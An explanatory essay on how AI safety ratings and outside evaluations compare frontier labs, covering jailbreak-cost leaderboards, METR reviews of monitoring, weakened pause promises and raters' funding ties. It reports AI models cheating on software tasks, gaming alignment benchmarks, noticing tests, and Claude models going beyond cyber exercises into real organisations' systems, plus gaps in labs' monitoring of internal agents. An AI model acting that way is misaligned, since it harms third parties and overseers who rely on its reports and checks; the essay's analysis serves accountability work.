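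Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company colours its scores in particular categories. This could easily happen with AI companies. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and a reviewer who agrees with it might give the company the benefit of the doubt across domains. In Winter 2025, Anthropic had the best score in every domain, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A rater effect could explain that result, but so could Anthropic really being better in every domain. Outsiders can't tell which, because FLI keeps the individual grades confidential. SaferAI is less prone to this problem because it has to justify each mark with a quotation.

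Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against adopting a single standard for ESG ratings, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, let companies manipulate it and discourage better ones. They still find some signal in the noisy ratings. The same is probably true for AI. If every rater used SaferAI's published list of 65 criteria, for example, companies could game their ratings more easily.

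### Borrowed evidence

Combining several ratings tends to cancel out mistakes that raters make separately, but not mistakes they share, and the AI raters have borrowed from each other. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) imported SaferAI's assessment into its Safety Frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's tracker of research papers into its Existential Safety domain. Together these domains make up a third of FLI's overall grade. Semafor wrote that SaferAI's report aligned with FLI's, released the same day, but some of that agreement came from FLI's use of SaferAI's assessment.

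The companies rank in the same order without those two domains, so the borrowing doesn't decide who comes first. The remaining letter grades average 3.1 for Anthropic, 2.4 for OpenAI, 2.0 for DeepMind, 1.3 for xAI and 1.0 for Meta. FLI's reviewers also did their own grading and could have disagreed with SaferAI's reading of the evidence.

Several of the ratings also share contributors. Stein-Perlman, who built AI Lab Watch, co-wrote the Cambridge review. AI Lab Watch and the review both ranked Anthropic first, DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and Meta well behind. Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley co-wrote the Berkeley profile and sat on FLI's panel in 2025.

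The raters' shared reliance on company documents matters more than either kind of overlap. All three read Anthropic's RSP, and FLI and AI Lab Watch also read its system cards and research papers. If a system card overstated something, it would mislead both FLI's panel and AI Lab Watch's Stein-Perlman, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A fourth rating based on the same card would probably repeat the error.

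## Tests of the models and reviews with inside access

Some outside groups test the models themselves or send people into the companies to see what staff can see, so they don't have to rely on what the companies publish. In the tests, Anthropic's models do clearly better than Google's and xAI's, but the main comparison of 2026 found no difference between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's.

Reviews with inside access are less favorable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, agreed in October 2026 that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

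### What it costs to get past the safeguards

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by how hard they are to misuse. Its team ran the same attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts, to see whether the models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it. Each model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

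| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Developer's FLI grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 if one exists | C+ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 if one exists | C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone | F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same overall grade from FLI, yet by these estimates OpenAI's model would cost more than 46 times as much to break. Most of what FLI grades has little to do with jailbreaks, so the grade is of very little use for judging which company's model is more likely to help a poisoner. A year earlier, AI Lab Watch had put the two companies one percentage point apart on preventing misuse, so its scores wouldn't have helped either.

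Anthropic and OpenAI share first place, but their models may not be equally hard to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, so the $14,000 figure is probably below the true cost of finding one. The two would still tie if one model took $20,000 to break and the other $2 million.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team tried a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. The prices assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find, which may differ from what anyone would pay for one.

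A narrower failure can still be serious. In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the reported reason was that Amazon had found a jailbreak that let it use the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models offered just as much help. The model returned on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking such attempts.

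That jailbreak might never have counted as universal under FAR.AI's definition. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so the model's good score may be partly due to the repair.

### How the models behave

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit whose director advises xAI, compares models on a wider range of dangers. Its Risk Index averages six tests into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover:

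- answering biology questions that could also help a weapon-maker
- resistance to jailbreaks
- giving false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- deliberate harm in text adventure games
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions

When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched the index in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with a score of 33.6, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model at the time on most capability benchmarks, came ninth. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the result is better evidence about their work in 2025 than about their current models.

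The index also combines very different measures. If a developer cut its model's overconfidence score by 30 points, the model would gain five points on the index without becoming any harder to misuse. Although Opus 4.5 ranked first, Anthropic's own audit found it somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks, sometimes dishonest, and inclined to notice when it was being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

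Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Her point also applies to FLI's Current Harms grades, because their indicators include CAIS's benchmarks (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Because of this overlap, Anthropic's first place on the CAIS index isn't fully separate evidence from its good FLI grade in that domain.

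METR has compared misbehaviour more directly. According to CAIS, in mid-2026 METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting the misbehaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. METR (2026) had already measured several Claude models on its software tasks, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, so the comparison very likely included Anthropic's models. If so, Claude was caught cheating less often than OpenAI's model, though the ranking doesn't show how much less.

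Claude has also overstepped in testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

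In four other incidents, Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's misconfigured set-up left them online. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth and found it in August only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

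Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was too favorable to the company. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the letter among several criticisms of the company and reports that Dario Amodei accepts Anthropic could have handled it better.

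These incidents are bad, but they don't show how Anthropic compares with its rivals, because the figures cover only Anthropic's models. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will also find incidents that a company that searches less thoroughly would miss, so FLI's indicator for harmful incidents could penalise companies for searching thoroughly.

Claude led on the CAIS index and tied with OpenAI's model on FAR.AI's leaderboard. It probably cheated less than OpenAI's model on METR's tasks, but it scored slightly lower on the Stanford benchmark that FLI used in 2025. Google's models did worse than Claude on both the CAIS index and the leaderboard.

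### From the model to the company

A good result shows that one product withstood what the testers tried on the day of the test. A company could achieve this by spending heavily on the filters around its public chatbot while being careless about everything else. FAR.AI's test of Fable 5 doesn't cover Claude Mythos, the version without those safeguards that Anthropic gives to trusted organisations. It also doesn't cover models that staff use before release or the risk that someone steals the weights. Jailbreak tests can't show whether managers would delay a launch either.

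Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued that testers who examine only a model may miss the effect of its harness, the software that lets it carry out tasks as an agent. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. METR (2026) now prefers assessing a company at regular intervals to assessing a single model at its release.

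A failed test is stronger evidence about a company than a pass is. FAR.AI found that every weakness it exploited belonged to a known class of attack, with defences that other developers already use. Google and xAI could therefore have done better without new science, so their poor results are reasonable evidence that they put less effort into this problem. A pass has more possible explanations. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which reflects well on both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic had also just lost all its Fable 5 users for nearly three weeks because of a jailbreak, which would have given any company a strong commercial reason to fix the problem.

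### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's RSP requires regular reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment, which is when an AI system has aims or habits that its developers didn't intend. The argument has many parts, but it comes down to three:

1. The models probably couldn't do much serious harm in secret.
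2. They are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that runs through all their behaviour.
3. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, Anthropic's safeguards would have a reasonable chance of stopping it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

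METR was most convinced by the part of Anthropic's argument that relies on its models' limited abilities. Those limits are not evidence that Anthropic manages risk well, and this part of the argument will weaken as Anthropic builds more capable models. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

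METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The monitoring consists mostly of automated checks on what Claude has been doing inside the company. Anthropic has separate measures meant to block harmful actions before they happen. If the checks miss things, the third part of the argument is weaker than it looks from outside.

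The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. They judged Anthropic's account of its monitoring without testing the monitoring itself, and a deeper review could have made it seem better or worse. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

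METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. The question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might speed up AI progress. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence had since come in, including its own tests.

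By November the disagreement was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. SaferAI gives companies credit for setting such thresholds whether or not they notice when a model has crossed one.

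### What this means for ratings built on public documents

FLI's panel graded Anthropic in June without the examples that METR later saw. Internal monitoring is one of the four indicators in FLI's Existential Safety domain, where Anthropic received a D+. If the reviewers had known about the weaknesses, they might have given it a lower grade.

Lowering the D+ to a D would take about 0.05 off Anthropic's overall score, and even an F would take off only about 0.22. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so it would still come first if nothing else changed, even if an outside expert found that it has no working way to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI's score wouldn't change at all, because it covers only written promises.

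OpenAI's grade may be too generous for the same reason. Last summer, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two reviews had different methods and levels of access, so they can't show which company's monitoring was better, but they suggest that public ratings overestimate both companies in this area.

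Unpublished evidence doesn't always make a company look worse. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The public version should therefore give a fair idea of what METR found. Readers of an ordinary system card have no comparable assurance, because nobody outside the company has told them what is missing.

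### Who gets inside, and what they can publish

Anthropic has given METR more access in stages. For its first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted risk report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". Six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR's review of the misalignment section came out five days after the announcement, but METR had already agreed to do it on the old terms.

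Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. Letting evaluators see that information and report their conclusions is meant to solve this. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

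Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. The company has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, though, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic seems aware of the difference and has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support such evaluators.

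On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions mattered to its findings, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

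The evaluators had fewer rights in the monitoring exercise at OpenAI. METR agreed beforehand to publish only a short, general account, and OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive, "in its sole discretion". METR couldn't independently describe what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI's staff received the researchers' full 61-page report, while the leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted 38-page version. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems that affected its live safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

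This comparison favours Anthropic, but it covers only two agreements, and Anthropic had a full veto over the review that METR published in October. Both companies were also willing to let outsiders in partly because of outside pressure. Anthropic announced METR's new access after signing a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Cotra doubts that access alone will be enough. Companies rarely make precise, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and she argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence stays hidden behind expert judgement. In METR's November assessment, for example, METR and Anthropic researchers looked at the same evidence, and both groups were unsure how to interpret much of it. Most of the best evidence is now redacted, so third parties can't try to interpret it themselves.

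## Whether the grades followed what companies did

A rating that measures safety should fall when a company lowers its standards. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating in October 2024, after the company replaced precise thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with vaguer ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but in July FLI raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from a C+ to a B-, while asking it to restore the promise.

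The grades also changed little when a company accepted a disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Companies seem to have disclosed more because of the ratings, but there is little sign that the ratings have changed any decision about training or releasing a model.

### Vaguer thresholds in October 2024

Anthropic's first RSP set its autonomy threshold at a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks, which would count as an early sign that a model could replicate itself. The October 2024 version had no such figure. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the nearest equivalent, the ability to "fully automate the work" of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anyone with the test results can check a success rate, but two careful people could easily disagree about whether a model can do a junior researcher's whole job.

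SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it. Explicit limits aren't always better, though, since a model could pass the listed tasks and be harmless, or fail them and be dangerous in some other way.

In their 2026 paper, Stelling and colleagues found the same problem across the industry. Some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and because they kept no log of changes, outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The researchers concluded that the frameworks might work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. The law has started to help, since California now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog, according to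 the Future of Life Institute.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training or hold back a release if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous ability and the safeguards weren't ready.

From the start, the promise had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the exception so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

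In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to keep its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It now presents harder measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing its models, as recommendations for the whole industry. It will delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead.

Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

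Anthropic also raised the capability threshold for some of its duties. Its old policy required an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, and Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case even then.

In exchange, Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports, which also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund stress that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

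### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. It says that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for the change for about a year. He defended it as an improvement rather than a sad necessity, citing three problems with the old rule.

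The next set of safeguards would have required protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

The rule also put pressure on the people who judged the models, because they knew that declaring a model over the threshold could seriously harm the company. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

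Karnofsky's last point is that a company may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe, while nobody can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone in these conditions would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He accepts that pausing alone might someday be right, but he doesn't want to promise it in advance.

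Williams and Freund came to support the change on balance, but they also raised strong objections. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Releasing it after publishing a report that admits the risk is unacceptable would draw much less. A real pause would also have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them, so some now trust its other commitments less.

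They also argue that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if competitors' behaviour is the real problem. They say it could also have made some easy promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing more capable models.

Karnofsky is right that if triggering a rule would force the company to stop, staff have a reason to find that no model has triggered it. Version 3.0 only partly solves this, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger its rivals already pose. That gives it a reason to find that its own share is small. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision.

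The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic removed the rule when its leaders expected it to start constraining them. Karnofsky is probably right that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. But if a company can remove a promise shortly before it takes effect, a grade that credits the promise is a poor guide to the company's future conduct. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

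### Pause promises at other companies

Four leading companies have now weakened promises of this kind. The Future of Life Institute gives the earlier and later terms.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards | Halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | April 2025 |
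| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | First "may involve" a hold, then no commitment | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only while it has a significant lead | February 2026 |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold | "Develop with Mitigations" | April 2026 |

OpenAI's exception requires it to acknowledge the change publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and stay more protective than the rival. Meta also changed its rule for the next lower threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

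One FLI reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks across the industry. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises before Anthropic changed its own. Meta followed six weeks after Anthropic, which is consistent with the reviewer's claim, though Meta could have had its own reasons.

Anthropic's retreat still matters more than other companies' because many of them modelled their frameworks on its RSP. Williams and Freund worry that others will cite Anthropic to justify lowering their commitments without adding the reports and roadmaps that came with version 3.0. FLI's reviewers saw a similar danger in every policy that depends on what competitors do, since each company can use the others as an excuse.

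### Why Anthropic's grade rose anyway

The most likely explanation for the B- is the grading scale that FLI gave its reviewers. A B in this domain means a robust framework that covers the key risks, defines thresholds and oversight, and has only minor gaps. A C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. None of the descriptions from A to F mentions whether a company has kept its earlier promises or how easily it can drop its current ones.

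A reviewer who followed this scale could give a detailed policy a higher grade and condemn the retreat in the comments. This is roughly what happened. The panel praised the RSP's detail, and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change on pauses.

The reviewers also had more material to read, including Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company had updated in March 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the RSP leaves out. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic wrote it to meet its legal obligations. Lawmakers may therefore deserve some of the credit for the fuller documentation.

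New outside review probably explains less than it seems to. FLI's grading sheet called an annual third-party check "a positive change from previous commitments", but Williams and Freund list the same check among the commitments that Anthropic maintained, so it may not have been new. The check covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the models are safe.

Outside review of the Risk Reports is a newer idea. Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. METR had reviewed some of Anthropic's reports when no review was required, and the panel may have given the company credit for that.

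The change could also be partly noise. Robert Trager of Oxford joined the panel for this edition, and FLI doesn't reveal who graded which domain. If FLI rounds down, as it appears to, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7 and a B- from 2.7 to just under 3.0, so the score could have risen by anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.7. The grade could have risen for any of these reasons without the reviewers thinking that dropping the pause made Anthropic safer.

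### Conduct that cost something

Actions that lose a company money or customers are better evidence of its priorities than documents, because they are harder to fake. The clearest case began two days after Anthropic published version 3.0.

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded terms that would allow "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models. On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei refused to drop the company's bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

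In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. It ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI had announced its own deal for classified networks on 28 February. It added wording against domestic surveillance after a public backlash.

In the same week, Anthropic weakened one safety promise and lost substantial business by keeping another. The refusal may have helped its reputation with some customers and recruits, but it is still strong evidence that the company will give up business over a principle. It is weaker evidence about how the company would handle catastrophic risk, because the dispute was over how a government could use the models.

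Anthropic had also taken on military work early and willingly. In November 2024 it partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025 it launched models for national security customers that "refuse less" when handling classified material. Claude reportedly appeared on officials' screens in January 2026 during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela. The Future of Life Institute warned its reviewers that some claims about military use rested on contested or unverified reports.

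None of this visibly changed Anthropic's grade for Current Harms, which was a B- in both July 2025 and July 2026. The panel explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, so there is no sign that OpenAI or Google lost marks for accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. Military use is also only one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up less than 2% of the overall grade.

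Broken promises to publish reports had little visible effect on scores either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card. Google's FLI score rose from 1.55 in the last edition before the release to 1.76 in the first one after it, though FLI had changed its indicators in between. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, and its score fell only from 1.23 to 1.17 in the next edition.

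Companies' conduct on whistleblowing did affect their grades. FLI rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy at 4.7 out of 10, not far below Anthropic's 5.7, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4. But Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and now faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers said this counted against Meta, which got a D+ for Governance & Accountability. They had this evidence because FLI has a separate indicator for how companies have treated people who speak up, but it has no equivalent for whether companies have kept the promises in their safety frameworks.

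### Whether ratings change what companies do

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why public assessment might help. If one company makes a commitment, its rivals can't easily call it impractical. Detailed scores show a company where to improve. Research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

The best evidence that the ratings had an effect is what companies disclosed to the raters. Google DeepMind and Meta haven't published their full whistleblowing policies, but they described them in answers to FLI's survey. Those details might have stayed private if FLI hadn't asked. Participation has been mixed, since Meta skipped the survey in July 2025 but answered it in 2026, while xAI stopped answering.

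In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published one too. FLI's attention may have contributed, but so may regulation. A California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and the EU's code suggests publishing whistleblowing policies online.

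Legal deadlines, rather than the grades, may also explain the fuller safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated theirs as American and European rules approached. Low grades alone seem to have had much less effect. Z.ai has appeared in all four editions without scoring above a D and still has no published framework. DeepSeek has none either, after appearing in three.

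Companies don't always keep the practices they are praised for, either. Anthropic dropped the human uplift trial that FLI had singled out. A company can also respond to a low score by questioning the method, as Google DeepMind did when SaferAI gave it one.

Raters also tell companies what to put in their policies. FLI checks whistleblowing policies against 29 published items, including whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. OpenAI got full marks on both and Anthropic got zero. Anthropic could raise its score by adding two sentences to its policy. Employees would be better off if it then met those deadlines, but its score would rise even if it didn't, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. All nine companies got zero for measuring whether their reporting system works, which they can't fix just by rewording a policy.

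Written commitments can still change behaviour. Karnofsky credits the old RSP with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which needed help from many departments with other priorities. Staff cooperated partly because the company had announced the goal and would be embarrassed to miss it, and a rater can add to that embarrassment.

Karnofsky now thinks companies should compete more on the quality of their risk reports and roadmaps than on policy wording. If he is right, raters should spend more time checking those reports, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. But a report mostly describes what a company has already decided, and outsiders can hold a company to something in advance only if it has made a commitment. A rater who ignored policy wording would have missed the February 2026 change.

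## How independent the raters are

FLI and METR refuse donations from AI companies, and AI Lab Watch had no funding. But the investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round sits on FLI's board, and some of the funding for METR and FAR.AI comes from other investors in that round.

These ties don't show that any score is biased. Funding is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's first-place rankings, since the unfunded AI Lab Watch ranked it first by a clear margin. It is harder to rule out that the raters share Anthropic's view of which dangers matter and so ask about things Anthropic was already doing.

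### Founders and funders

| Rater | Founders | Main sources of money | Ties to companies it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Endowment from Vitalik Buterin | Tallinn invested in Anthropic; Krakovna has worked at Google DeepMind |
| SaferAI | Siméon Campos | Grants and donations | Helped G42 write its framework |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | None | None declared |
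| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave, Karl Berzins | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others | May sell consulting to AI developers |
| METR | Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI | The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and many others | Free use of companies' models |

Jaan Tallinn is the most direct tie between a rater and a developer. Anthropic (2021) announced that he had led its $124 million funding round, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still lists him as one of its five directors in *Our people*. According to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography, he was also on the board of the Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks FLI uses.

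The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't need Tallinn's money. Its largest donor by far is Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who has no role in its decisions, according to FLI's *Finances*. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, drawing largely on its endowment. It refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic as an example. In explaining Tallinn's role, FLI describes his past donations and says that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, but doesn't mention his investment in Anthropic.

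In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also denies any affiliation with effective altruism (EA) or longtermism. But by the end of 2022 it had received $1.9 million from EA's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises much of Tallinn's giving.

FAR.AI and METR have closer links to these funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, three of which are linked to people who bought Anthropic shares in 2021. Coefficient Giving distributes Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, Schmidt Sciences belongs to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and SFF is Tallinn's main channel for donations. The other two are a research centre at Georgetown University and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry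 body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

FAR.AI's policy also allows it to earn money from the companies whose models it tests. Under *We are committed to transparency*, it can sell consulting to AI developers as long as this brings in no more than 10% of its revenue. FAR.AI promises to say when paid work has informed its research, but it may sign confidentiality agreements that prevent it from discussing a client's unreleased models.

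METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it significant free access to their models. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, people giving on SFF's recommendation, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It now refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Previously, Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they came from employees outside senior management and made up less than half its funding. The change matters more now that Anthropic's listing has made many of its staff rich.

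SaferAI is much smaller. Campos previously co-founded EffiSciences, a French group that trains people in responsible AI, according to the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos*. SaferAI said in an appeal on Manifund, a grants platform popular with EA donors, that it would use part of its next $300,000 to pay Campos, who had been living on other grants instead of a salary.

### FLI's reviewers

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its seven panel members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". None of their published biographies mentions a job at a company in the index. Several mention work on the risks that the index covers:

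- Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
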